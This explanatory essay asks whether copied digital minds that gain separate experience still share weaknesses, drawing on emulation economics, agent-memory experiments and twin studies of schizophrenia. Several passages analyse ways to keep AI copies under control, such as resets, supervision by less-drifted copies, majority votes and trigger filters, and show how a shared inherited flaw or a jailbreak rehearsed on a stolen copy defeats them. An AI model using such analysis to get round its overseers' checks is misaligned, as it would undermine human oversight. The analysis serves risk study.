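# Whether separate experience after copying makes digital minds meaningfully different

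## What is copied, what changes afterwards, and how shared weakness is measured

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. One kind is the emulation, a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain that behaves as that person would. People also use the term more loosely for AI systems built on large neural networks. Anyone with access to a piece of software can copy it exactly, as often as the hardware allows, which is not possible with a living brain. The copies could then do different work, meet different people and form different memories. In *Digital People FAQ*, part of a Cold Takes blog series on the long-run future, each digital copy at first thinks just like the person it came from, but the copies' experiences and ways of thinking then diverge.

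Copies that drift apart may still share weaknesses. If the original gives in to flattery, falls ill under strain, or tells a password to anyone who sounds official, every copy starts with the same weakness. After a thousand copies have led separate lives, one trick might still work on all of them, or their weaknesses might have become different enough that an attacker would have to start again with each. This affects how much anyone could safely entrust to a workforce of copies, because people employ several guards or auditors on the assumption that they will seldom all fail in the same way at once.

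Nobody can currently test how separate experience changes copies of a human-like mind. Digital people are impossible today, as Cold Takes acknowledges, chiefly because neuroscientists cannot yet observe in enough detail what a brain does. The available evidence is indirect and comes from theoretical work on emulated people, research on identical twins, and experiments on neural networks that engineers copied and then ran or trained apart. These sources differ in what the copies had in common at the start and in how researchers count a shared weakness.

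### What a copy starts with, and where experience lodges

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and on the program that runs them. A copy is a second file containing the same numbers. Copying an emulation of a person would duplicate the person's skills, habits, temperament and memories up to that moment, along with any flaws. The split is the moment when two copies stop receiving the same inputs or training. Whatever differs between them from then on is separate experience, which present AI systems can hold at three levels: context, stored memory and changed weights.

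Context is the text a model receives as input at a given moment, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any searches it has run. The model no longer has this text once the conversation ends. Two copies in two conversations are the same network with different inputs. If their inputs were swapped, their behaviour would swap too, apart from differences caused by randomness in how such models choose words.

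*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes how AI agents store memories that outlast a conversation. An agent turns some of what happens to it, such as tool results, partial plans and feedback, into candidate memories. The system then merges these into its store, resolving conflicts and discarding entries of little use. When the agent next has to act, a retrieval step looks up whatever seems relevant and gives it to the model. The agent's action is then a function of its observations, the task and the retrieved memory. As long as the weights don't change, every copy computes the same function. Given the same task and observations, two copies with very different stores will therefore behave alike when retrieval finds nothing relevant, and any weakness that no stored memory addresses will remain.

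The deepest changes are to the weights, some of which are altered by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), so that the copies become different networks. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) contrasts this with editing the written self-description that some agents load at every session. Such an edit changes the instruction, whereas a change to the weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction".

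Tallam also ran a small experiment that isolates the effect of memory. An agent built on the model GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description that favoured caution. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. A second model then scored how strongly the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data, showed the decisive style. The cautious agent had scored 2.0 and the edited one scored 7.0. When Tallam restored the original self-description but left the memories in place, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The cautious agent and the restored one are in effect two copies with the same weights and instructions but different memories. Because the experiment used only five tasks and one automated judge,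 it is better evidence that memory can shift an agent's style than of how large the shift is. It also tested a style of answering, which may be easier to shift than a flaw.

Brains do not separate the three depths in this way. A person's memories are stored in the connections between neurons, so an emulation that remembered its morning would already have changed its weights, though only slightly compared with the changes made over a lifetime. In that respect, emulations in different jobs would be more like lightly fine-tuned networks than identical agents with different notes.

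### Vulnerability and failure

A vulnerability is a disposition to fail under some condition, and it leads to a failure only when that condition occurs. Suppose a firm copies a digital accountant that will pay any invoice if the message with it sounds urgent and seems to come from the director. One copy goes to the sales office, receives such a message in March and pays. Another goes to payroll, where nobody ever sends one. The firm's records show one failure and one clean history, but the second copy would also have paid, because its separate experience has not changed the disposition they share.

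Twin researchers have to count failures that occur in ordinary life, and those counts reflect both shared vulnerability and shared exposure. Neural network researchers can give both copies the same test, for instance by taking a jailbreak (an input that makes a model do what it was trained to refuse) that worked on one copy and trying it on the other.

Medical statisticians deal with the gap by assuming a hidden quantity. *Shared etiology of type 1 diabetes and Hashimoto's thyroiditis*, a population-based twin study, assumes that everyone has an unobserved liability to a disease, that this liability follows a bell curve across the population, and that only people whose liability exceeds a threshold develop the disease. Both twins in a pair can be close to the threshold with only one past it, in which case a doctor would record one patient and one healthy sibling.

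### When the split occurs

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg that splits at conception or within days of it. At that point they share their DNA but have no brains, skills or memories. Their conditions can differ even in the womb. *Genetic and environmental factors of schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder* (Imamura, Morimoto and colleagues, 2020) cites twin transfusion syndrome, in which blood passes unequally between twins who share a placenta. One twin alone may also acquire mutations, or chemical changes that alter how genes work. Geneticists count all of this as non-shared environment. In twin research, that term covers more than experience, because it includes everything that makes twins raised together differ, including chance and measurement error.

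Fine-tuned networks split much later. Their common ancestor, the pretrained model, has already had most of the training any of them will get. Tallam compares pretraining to an inherited biological endowment, but the comparison is loose because a pretrained model, unlike a newborn, can already write an essay. A copied adult would split later still, with schooling, profession, phobias and bad habits already in place. In a Cold Takes scenario, the law at first allows only people 18 and over to make digital copies of themselves.

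Twins therefore share less at the split than copies would. They usually have a similar upbringing afterwards, which makes them more alike than their common start alone would, but copied adults would share exactly the same upbringing because it happened before the split. Other things equal, one would expect copied adults to have more weaknesses in common than twins do. However, copies' experiences after the split might differ more than twins' do. Twins mostly grow up in the same country and in similar circumstances, while an employer could put copies to work in conditions that differ more than those of any two siblings, and could also retrain them.

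### Base rate, concordance and correlation

The two main numbers used to measure shared weakness are the base rate, p, which is how often the failure occurs, and the concordance, c, which is the chance that one member of a pair fails given that the other does. Twin studies look at one condition across thousands of pairs, so p is the share of people who have the condition. Studies of copied networks usually test one pair of models against many attacks, so p is the share of attacks that succeed.

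Researchers measure concordance in two ways, and the results can differ by almost a factor of two. The pairwise rate is the share of pairs with at least one affected member in which both are affected. The probandwise rate is the share of affected individuals for whom the other member of the pair is also affected, so a pair with two affected members counts twice. *Thinking positively*, a study of the genetics of high intelligence, included 28,339 pairs of ordinary siblings in which at least one was highly intelligent, and in 3,302 of them both were. These pairs give a pairwise rate of 12% and a probandwise rate of 21%. Here c is the probandwise rate, because only that rate gives the probability that one member of a pair will fail if the other has failed.

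A high concordance can still mean very little. Knaeble, Osting and Tshiaba (2023), in *Observational Causality Testing*, take from earlier research a concordance of 67% for smoking among identical twins. That looks like a strongly shared habit until one learns that 65% of the people in the lung-disease data they set beside it had smoked. The remedy is to subtract what chance would produce and divide by the most that could have been left:

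correlation = (c − p) / (1 − p)

The result is 0 when one copy's failure carries no information about the other's, and 1 when they always fail together. For smoking it is about 0.06, but this figure only illustrates the formula, because the twins and the patients came from different populations. When a condition is rare, chance accounts for almost none of the concordance, so the correlation is close to the concordance itself. van den Berg and Hjelmborg (2012), in *Genetic Analysis of Rare Disorders*, put the base rate of cleft lip in Danish boys at 0.07% and the concordance in identical twins at about 36%, which gives a correlation of about 0.36. The uncertainty range for the concordance is 12% to 62%, because only eleven identical pairs had an affected boy. For schizophrenia, the correlation is likewise close to the 33% concordance that Imamura and colleagues report.

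The correlation can also be read as the chance that a twin is affected if the other is, minus the chance if the other is not, which is how van den Berg and Hjelmborg define it. A third reading matters most for copies. If two copies have nothing in common except what they had at the split, the correlation is the fraction of the variation in outcomes that was already determined at the split. Twins continue to share influences afterwards, which raises the correlation, so Knaeble and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on how far a person's prior propensity determines the outcome. They note that twins reared apart give a tighter limit.

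### The liability model

A correlation describes two copies. To work out what happens to nine, or a thousand, one needs a model of how their risks hang together, and the usual choice builds each copy's liability from a shared part and a part of its own:

liability = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × E

S is drawn once for the whole group and E is drawn separately for each copy, both from the standard bell curve. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two copies' liabilities, and the square roots keep the total spread the same for every ρ. A copy fails when its liability passes a threshold, set so that each copy fails with probability p. When a group of copies faces the same attack, S represents how well the attack suits the weaknesses they all inherited, and E represents the effect of separate experience on each copy's resistance, plus luck.

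The best recent statements of this model come from finance, where the failures are loan defaults and S is the state of the economy. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, derives its exact behaviour for a finite group of borrowers. van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, does the same for a version that underlies the international rules for bank capital. The same algebra applies to copied minds.

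If nine copies each have a 1/2 chance of falling to a certain kind of attack, and their liabilities correlate at 1/2, then the threshold is zero and the two square roots are equal. A copy therefore falls exactly when S + E is above zero, which means its own E is greater than −S. Since −S follows the same bell curve as each E, −S and the nine Es are ten independent draws from one distribution. The number of copies that fall is the number of Es greater than −S. Because −S is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten draws, that number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with a 10% chance of each.

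Palaisti's formulas give the same answer by a different method. Once S is known, all nine copies have the same chance of falling. With these values, that chance is equally likely, before S is known, to be anything between 0 and 1. Thomas Bayes showed in the eighteenth century that every possible number of falls is then equally likely, a result that *Exchangeable Testing Against an Unknown Benchmark* (2026) recounts and extends.

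| Nine copies, each falling with probability 1/2 | Average number that fall | All nine fall | At least one falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 4.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Partly diverged (ρ = 1/2) | 4.5 | 10% | 90% |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

In this example, divergence makes it much less likely that every copy fails and much more likely that at least one does, while the average failure rate stays the same. The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Palaisti proves that, with p held fixed, a higher ρ always makes both "all fail" and "none fail" more likely in any group of two or more.

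Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. If all nine copies know the same password, one breach is enough to lose it, so divergence raises the risk from 50% to 90%. If they are keeping watch and any one of them can raise the alarm, divergence cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. If they decide by majority vote, the chance that five or more fall is 50% in every row of the table. These figures assume that separate experience leaves each copy's own chance of falling, p, at 1/2. Training that made every copy more resistant would lower p, but copies could gain that resistance without diverging.

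The example also shows how well one copy's outcome predicts another's. The chance that two given copies both fall is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, a standard formula that *Differentially Private Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Copula Correlations* (2026) derives. At ρ = 1/2 this chance is 1/3, so the concordance is 2/3 and the correlation between outcomes is only 1/3, although the liabilities correlate at 1/2. Recording only whether each copy fell or held discards information about its liability, so the observed correlation understates how much the copies share. Outcomes from more copies improve the prediction. By Laplace's rule of succession, after A copies have fallen and B have held, the next falls with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). The ninth copy therefore falls with probability 9/10 if the first eight fell and 1/10 if they held. If the copies were independent, the probability would be 1/2 in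 both cases.

Adding copies does not reduce the variance that comes from what they share. In van der Burgt's formula, the variance of the fraction that fails is p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n)V, where p is each copy's probability of failing, n is the number of copies and V is the variance that the shared part alone produces. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches V, which is 1/12 in the example. Among a thousand partly diverged copies, the fraction that fails could still be anywhere from none to all, whereas among a thousand independent copies it would nearly always be close to half.

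When failures are rare, the shared part looks smaller than it is. Van der Burgt tabulates a case in which each loan fails with probability 1% and the liabilities correlate at 0.193. If the loans are treated as copies, any two have a concordance of about 3.3% and a correlation between outcomes of about 0.02, which researchers studying pairs could easily dismiss as noise. Yet the chance that five copies all fail is about one in 2.6 million, nearly 3,900 times the one in ten billion expected if they were independent. The chance that at least one of the five fails hardly changes, at 4.7% with the shared part and 4.9% without it. If the five copies were identical, the chance that all fail and the chance that at least one fails would both be 1%.

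Figures this far out in the tail depend heavily on the assumed bell curve, and researchers disagree about how far to rely on it. Van den Berg and Hjelmborg see it as an advantage of plain concordance rates that they don't require this assumption. *Thinking positively* instead prefers correlations between liabilities, arguing that concordances don't account for the base rate. The simple model also gives every pair of copies the same ρ. But copies could themselves be copied, and two that split last week would share more than two that split years ago, so a weakness could be common in one branch of copies and absent from another.

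## Emulated people copied into different jobs

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about copied workers since the 1990s, argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that cheap copying would make evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Employers would make the most copies of capable people willing to work for very little, so most emulations would soon be copies of such people. This would happen only if copies kept the temperament of the person they came from.

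In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes discussed whether a vast number of poor copies of one person should count as many poor people or as one rich one. Hanson also leaned towards thinking that copies would diverge quickly enough for society to treat them mostly as separate people. Hughes agreed, except that copies in constant close contact might never become separate. Neither answer settles how alike the copies' weaknesses would be.

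### Restarting from a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described groups of copies whose members would each accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. One attraction of such a group is that an organisation could learn what motives and loyalties its members would start with. It could put earlier copies of the same saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software as they responded.

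Shulman recognised that different experiences might then change the copies' values. His solution was for each copy to agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced in its job by a fresh copy of the same saved state. A government could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one person whose politics never changed, and there might be as many of these copies as other residents.

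The same procedure would raise output. An employer could save an emulation regularly, find the state in which it worked best, and start a copy from that state for each short task. For a longer job, one copy would first learn what the job required, and the employer would then save that copy and start new copies from it to do the subtasks.

Shulman's argument is about loyalty, and applying it to weaknesses is an inference. Restarting a copy removes only what it has acquired since the save. In the liability model, this removes most of E, the part specific to each copy, and leaves S, the shared part, unchanged. For example, if the saved clerk gives in to anyone who bursts into tears, so will the clerk at every counter and the copies that replace them tomorrow.

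Restarting could even preserve a weakness that experience would have corrected. A clerk who hands over a file on Monday and learns that evening that the caller was lying will be warier on Tuesday. A fresh copy started on Tuesday won't know about the call, so the same lie could fool it.

Uniformity also helps defenders. Testers who find a flaw in one fresh copy have found it in all of them, and they only have to repair the saved state. Tests on long-lived copies go out of date as the copies change. But an attacker with a stolen copy could also benefit from uniformity, by rehearsing in private until something worked and then using it at any counter on any day. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy run by emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) expects most ems to fear mind-theft, though for other reasons, such as torture, slavery and the exposure of secrets.

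Shulman also suggested putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education, testing them, and using the best as the template for the next generation. The workforce would be varied only during the experiment, and any flaw the tests missed would pass to everyone afterward. Shulman discusses a similar danger, that under fierce competition an alteration that raised both productivity and the risk of insanity might spread to every group that wanted to stay in business.

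### Learning different jobs

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that when copies take on different tasks and adapt to them, there may be no easy way to merge their minds into one that has all the adaptations. An employer could pick the copy that does best on average, but that copy may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. An organisation that allowed only short-lived copies of one central emulated person could therefore lose a great deal of innovation.

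The difficulty of merging would presumably apply to defences as well as skills. Suppose nine copies of the clerk spend a year in different offices, and each learns to recognise a different swindle. The organisation could make one of them the new template, but it would lose the other eight lessons. It could keep all nine, but each would still be vulnerable to eight of the swindles. It could also give every copy a written list of all nine warnings, which should be enough for swindles a clerk can recognise from a description, but less so for those that take practice to spot.

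Hanson also objected that Shulman seemed to picture a mind's values as a small file that an engineer could install unchanged in every part of a large system. Hanson doubted that values separate so cleanly from the rest of a mind. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may also change their values, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of work.

Shulman later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which accepts much of this as a description of people. It observes that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experience might occasionally shift them. The report mostly discusses newly designed AI, which it expects to arrive before emulations. If weaknesses are mixed in with skills in the same way, training for a job could remove some weaknesses and add others, and it would be hard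 to predict which. Finding out whether two specialists copied from one original still share a given flaw would require testing both.

In an addendum, Hanson acknowledged that much uniformity would arise without any superorganism. He wrote that there would be some efficient scale of training at which all the workers doing a range of tasks were copies of the same intensely trained em. *The Age of Em* adds that employers would want productivity to vary widely among trainees but little among workers.

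On that account, copies differ mostly between jobs and little within any one job. I think this matters more for shared weakness than the question of merging does, because an attacker usually wants something that a particular job controls. A thief who is after the payroll deals only with payroll clerks, so it doesn't hinder him that another copy of the same person has become a surgeon and grown harder to fool. A flaw that came from payroll training would be in every payroll clerk and no surgeon, while one that predates the training could be in both.

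### Spurs, careers and clans

The ems in Hanson's book differ greatly in how much separate experience they have. A spur is a copy that an em makes at the start of a workday and that ends or retires by the end of the day. Many spur tasks take about an hour. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the chance to learn from the task is lost. Most ems would be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more. A spur copied from a 50-year-old em and working a twelve-hour day would have spent about 1/36,500 of its life apart from that em. Hanson's typical workers are therefore nearly as uniform as Shulman's, although the reason is cost rather than loyalty.

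One of Hanson's uses for spurs depends on this closeness. When one em has a secret it cannot share with a sceptical em, each puts a spur into a sealed "safe" that lets out only a single bit of information, such as yes or no. Because the sceptic's spur judges as he would, he learns whether he would agree if he knew what the other em knows. But an argument that would manipulate the sceptic would also manipulate his spur, and nobody outside the safe could examine the argument.

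A long career would give a copy more time to diverge. If a copy made at 50 worked until it was 200, three-quarters of its life would come after the copying. Hanson expects ems to lose their competitive edge within a few subjective centuries, because brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments. The later years may therefore change a copy less than their number suggests. Copies in different jobs would presumably become inflexible in different ways, but separate experience would still have given them all the same weakness.

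All the copies of one original human make up a clan. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most wages, and their members to trust the clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. An em could roughly predict its own life by watching older copies in the same job. Clans might also offer advice through a voice in the member's head, based on statistics from similar copies. Both practices would be useful only if copies still responded alike after the split. A clan could presumably use the same statistics to learn that its members tend to break down at a certain age or under a certain kind of manager. Hanson also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, which he thinks may make the clan's advice less useful.

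*Hanson's Predictions*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, quotes a passage from the book on how clans would hold together. Hanson suggests there that clans may discourage open disagreement and emphasise their shared mental style and early memories, because members' recent opinions and memories often differ. If he is right, a weakness rooted in mental style, such as a need to please, should last longer across a clan than one that rests on a recent opinion, such as misplaced trust in a supplier. The passage is about morale, though, so it is weak evidence for this. Shared early memories also put the whole clan at risk, because someone who learned from one copy what the original did at nineteen could blackmail all of them, and nothing the copies did afterwards would help.

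Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about what emulated people would want. He expects "robot-like" workers who identify with their owners' interests. Such workers would share a weakness, since an impostor who could pass for their owner might command any of them.

Copies may also keep receiving the same influences after they separate. Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, that digital minds made in our image would take their norms from their culture, much as people do, and that cheap travel and communication would push them towards a world monoculture. He adds that different groups might manage the transition to digital minds differently, which would push the other way. In a monoculture, the copies' values could drift far from the original's while staying close to one another's.

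### Checks that a shared flaw can defeat

Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution could control drift by resetting its systems often, having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, and putting important decisions to a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. In a footnote, they observe that redundancy easily removes "uncorrelated errors" and compare it to the rule that two operators must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

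Copies share any flaw that predates the split, so the errors it causes are correlated. Suppose an inherited flaw misleads every copy in 1% of cases, and drift misleads each copy independently in 9% of the rest. A single copy is then wrong in about 10% of cases. A majority vote of nine copies is wrong in about 1.05%, nearly all of it due to the inherited flaw, and adding voters cannot bring the rate below 1%. The institution can detect drift when the copies disagree, but it cannot tell from a unanimous vote whether they are right or have all made the same mistake.

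Another of their proposals would help with inherited flaws. If some argument or piece of information reliably causes trouble, the institution could build simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from the others. The flaw would remain, but the others would no longer encounter its trigger. This works only if someone has already discovered the trigger.

Shulman described a better safeguard, although he designed it against treachery. He imagined two distrustful states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, that enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Every team member could alert the outside world independently. To get past a team, an attacker would need a trick that worked on both lineages, and different people should share fewer weaknesses than copies of one person.

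Hanson likewise expects work teams to combine different thinking styles, and only one em from each clan to appear in any social setting. But he also expects employers to copy whole teams together, so every copy of a team would have the same combination of weaknesses.

Mixing lineages does not make the computers they run on more secure. Hanson writes that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault and disease. Caplan replies that computer viruses might trouble ems as germs trouble us. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that much of the risk depends on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They tentatively favour developing the technology openly, which they think would be safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Emulations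 of different people might all run on the same program, and a security flaw in it would expose every clan, whatever its members had learned since they were copied.

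## Schizophrenia and other psychiatric illness in identical twins

No medical records exist for emulations copied from the same mind, but Denmark and Norway have kept such records on twins for generations. Psychiatrists have studied schizophrenia in identical twins at length. Its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. It usually begins between the ages of 15 and 45, and about one person in a hundred develops it.

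### The Danish registers

In *Heritability of Schizophrenia and Schizophrenia Spectrum* (2018), Hilker, Helenius and colleagues matched the Danish Twin Register against the country's psychiatric register and followed 31,524 pairs of twins born between 1951 and 2000 until June 2011. When one identical twin had schizophrenia, the other also had it in 33% of cases. Among fraternal twins, who are genetically no more alike than ordinary siblings, the figure was 7%. From this difference, Hilker and colleagues estimated a heritability of 79%, or 73% for the wider group of schizophrenia-like disorders.

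The youngest twins were about 11 when the follow-up ended, so many who would later fall ill still looked healthy. The researchers corrected for this by giving extra weight to pairs they had observed for long enough, to represent similar pairs whose follow-up ended too early.

### Why earlier studies found a higher concordance

Older figures for identical twins are mostly higher. *Genetics of Schizophrenia* (Henriksen, Nordgaard and Jansson, 2017) gives 48% for European studies from 1963 to 1987 and 41% to 65% for European and Japanese studies from the 1990s. The psychiatrist Franz Kallmann reported 86% in 1946.

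Kringlen (2016), in *Twin research in Norway with special emphasis on psychiatric studies*, explains why Kallmann's concordance figure was so high. Kallmann relied on the staff of New York mental hospitals to tell him about twins, and they were more likely to know that a patient was a twin if they treated both members of the pair. American psychiatrists also used a very broad definition of schizophrenia at the time, so a pair might count as concordant even if the two patients had quite different symptoms. Kallmann then raised his original 69% to 86% to allow for twins who were still young enough to fall ill. This adjustment was too large, because when both twins develop schizophrenia, they usually do so within a short time of each other.

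Sampling can inflate the concordance figure even when staff recognise every twin. Suppose that both twins are ill in 20 of 100 pairs with at least one ill member. The true concordance is 40 out of 120, or 33%. A researcher who has a 10% chance of finding any given patient has two chances of finding a pair in which both are ill. On average the researcher finds 3.8 of those 20 pairs and 8 of the other 80. Counting every ill person in the pairs found gives 7.6 out of 15.6, or 49%. Counting only the patients found independently gives 4 out of 12, the correct 33%. Sullivan, Kendler and Neale (2003), in *Schizophrenia as a Complex Trait*, built corrections of this kind into their analysis of twelve older studies.

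The rate also depends on the method of counting. In a study from Nagasaki that Imamura and colleagues describe, the probandwise rate was 50% (11 of 22) and the pairwise rate was 39% (7 of 18). But this can't explain why the Danish figure is lower than the others, because Hilker and colleagues also used the probandwise rate.

Differences in diagnosis probably explain part of that gap. Kringlen checked 25,588 Norwegian pairs born between 1901 and 1930 against a national register of psychosis, and found 55 identical pairs in which at least one twin had schizophrenia. Concordance was 25% when he counted only registered hospital cases and 38% when he relied on his own examinations of the twins. The Danish study also depended on registers, so it may have missed some ill twins. Chance explains some of the rest, since 11 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 72%.

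Pepper, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between risk factors for schizophrenia and concordance*, applied modern diagnostic criteria to four older samples of systematically identified twins from Britain, Denmark and Norway. Their figures give a concordance of 56 out of 134, or 42%. Whether the true rate is closer to 33% or 42%, more than half of the identical twins of people with schizophrenia do not develop it.

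### How a mostly shared liability gives a concordance of one third

Under the liability model, a heritability of 79% is consistent with two out of three identical twins of patients not developing schizophrenia. If one person in a hundred falls ill, the threshold for illness lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average liability. The 33% concordance in identical twins then requires their liabilities to correlate at about 0.76, and the 7% concordance in fraternal twins requires a correlation of about 0.35. A common formula for heritability doubles the difference between these correlations, which gives 82%, close to the published estimate. Applied to the raw concordances, the same formula would give only 52%.

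So twins share about three-quarters of the variation in liability, yet the second twin usually stays well. The threshold is so high that people who cross it have generally had both a high shared risk and some bad luck that their twins did not have. On these figures, the average well twin of a patient still has a higher liability than about 95% of the population.

This calculation assumes a bell curve that nobody can observe directly, but Kringlen's examinations of the twins provide evidence that does not depend on that assumption. Among the identical twins of people with typical chronic schizophrenia, about 30% had the same kind of illness, another 30% to 35% had personality disorders or neurotic symptoms, and only about 30% were clinically normal. A register that records schizophrenia as simply present or absent would put the twins with personality disorders or neurotic symptoms in the same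 group as the normal ones.

Concordance also varies with the size of the twins' shared risk. In Pepper and colleagues' samples, it was 39% when neither parent had a psychotic disorder and 63% when one did, although only 16 twins had exactly one such parent. It was 54% when the illness began before age 23 and 30% when it began after 30. Unexpectedly, concordance was lower when the twins had an ill sibling, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for family size and other factors. Song, Pasman and colleagues (2024), in *Polygenic Risk Scores and Twin Concordance for Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder*, measured inherited risk directly by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Swedish twins with higher scores more often had an affected co-twin.

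A single concordance rate therefore averages over pairs with very different risks. If the same holds for digital minds, two copies of someone with a strong inherited risk would both fail more often than two copies of someone just below the threshold.

### The children of the well twin

When only one identical twin has schizophrenia, the cause might be the genes both twins carry or something that happened to the ill twin alone, such as a brain injury. The twins' children can help distinguish these explanations, because both twins' children should have a raised risk if the genes were responsible, and neither twin's should if the cause was an injury.

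The Danish psychiatrist Margit Fischer reported in 1971 that the two groups of children had the same risk. Gottesman and Bertelsen (1989), in *Confirming unexpressed genotypes for schizophrenia*, followed up her families in the national psychiatric register as of 1985, about 18 years after she studied them. They also added the children of fraternal twins, corrected the risks for age, and included schizophrenia-related disorders.

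| Pairs in which one twin was ill | Risk for the ill twin's children | Risk for the well twin's children |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| Fraternal | 17.4% | 2.1% |

The well identical twin had inherited the risky combination of genes and passed it on without ever falling ill, while the well fraternal twin had often not inherited it and so could not pass it on. Gottesman and Bertelsen concluded that a person can carry the vulnerability unexpressed until some environmental stress triggers it. They also inferred that injuries and viruses acting without a genetic vulnerability probably caused few of the cases in the families they studied.

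The numbers are small. Priol, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia*, put the number of children born to the well identical twins at 24, so 17.4% corresponds to about four people. Four cases out of 24 are compatible with a true risk of anything from 5% to 37%. Kringlen also objects that Fischer combined the children of pairs in which both twins were ill with the children of ill twins from the other pairs, and that hardly any of the children were examined in person. He finds it unlikely that the ill twins had almost three times as many children as the well ones, since people with schizophrenia tend to have fewer children.

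Kringlen and Gerd Cramer also published a study in 1989 of 22 Norwegian identical pairs in which one twin had schizophrenia. The ill twins had 28 adult children and the well twins had 45. Schizophrenia was more frequent among the ill twins' children, but the difference was not statistically significant. Henriksen and colleagues cite this as a second finding of similar risk. But Kringlen notes that schizophrenia-like disorders also tended to be rarer in the well twins' families, which might point to an effect of upbringing, and he considers all the available samples too small for a final conclusion.

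A sample of this size could easily miss a real difference. If 5 of the 28 children and 2 of the 45 had been ill (18% against 4%), the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The Norwegian study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the Danish one. The best evidence for an unexpressed vulnerability is the contrast between identical and fraternal twins in the Danish data, which is based on a handful of cases.

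Larger samples are hard to assemble. *Association between parental psychiatric conditions and offspring psychiatric, behavioral, and psychosocial outcomes*, a Swedish study, applied a similar design to psychiatric conditions in general and started with 15,603 children of 7,742 identical twins. The within-family comparison could use only cousins who differed in both their parent's condition and their own outcome, which left between 321 and 2,801 children, depending on the condition and outcome.

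### Three groups of symptoms

Two people with the same diagnosis may share few symptoms. Cardno, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples*, divided the symptoms of psychosis into three groups and measured how often identical twins shared each group. Positive symptoms are delusions and hallucinations. Negative symptoms are a loss of normal functions, which in this study meant restricted emotion and sparse speech. Disorganised symptoms are disordered thinking and emotions that do not fit the situation. The samples contained 317 identical and 145 fraternal pairs, counted probandwise, and included the Norwegian twins and Fischer's Danish twins.

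The combination of delusions and hallucinations had a concordance of 38% to 41% in identical twins and about 6% in fraternal twins, with a heritability of 81%. The results for the other two groups were broadly similar. But in a sample of patients with delusions and hallucinations from the Maudsley Hospital in London, the concordance was 55% for those who also had disorganised symptoms and 9.5% for those who did not. The estimated heritability was 90% with disorganised symptoms and 12% without them, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

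Cardno and colleagues call this evidence provisional. The link appeared in both the schizophrenia samples and the Maudsley sample, but neither result remained significant after they corrected for the number of symptom groups tested. When they restricted the analysis to strictly diagnosed schizophrenia and combined all five samples, the gap narrowed to 35% against 19% and was not significant.

The pattern is plausible because other research links cannabis use and childhood adversity more closely to delusions and hallucinations than to the other symptoms. If it holds up, two patients can have the same voices and false beliefs for different reasons. One patient's symptoms may come mostly from an inherited weakness shared with a twin, and the other's mostly from events in that patient's own life. Similarly, someone who found a copy of a digital mind behaving strangely would need to know whether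 the fault came from the original or from the copy's own experience before assuming that the other copies had it too.

### Bipolar disorder, depression and autism

Bipolar disorder, in which periods of elation alternate with depression, is highly heritable, like schizophrenia. *From Insulin Resistance to Mitochondrial Failure*, a 2026 review, puts the heritability of both at around 60% to 80% in twin studies. The concordance of bipolar disorder between identical twins depends heavily on how broadly psychiatrists define the disorder. Kringlen often found that when one identical twin had severe episodes of mania or depression, the other had milder mood swings that needed no treatment.

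| Condition | Findings in twins | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Concordance of 33% in identical twins and 7% in fraternal twins (Hilker and colleagues) | 79% |
| Bipolar disorder | High concordance in identical twins under a broad definition, quite low under a strict one (Kringlen) | 60–80% |
| Major depression | Surprisingly low genetic effect on common depression among Norwegian twins and siblings (Kringlen) | About 40% |
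| Autism | Pairwise concordance of 36% in identical twins, or 82% including milder traits, in a study of 21 pairs (Imamura and colleagues) | 37–93%, depending on the study |

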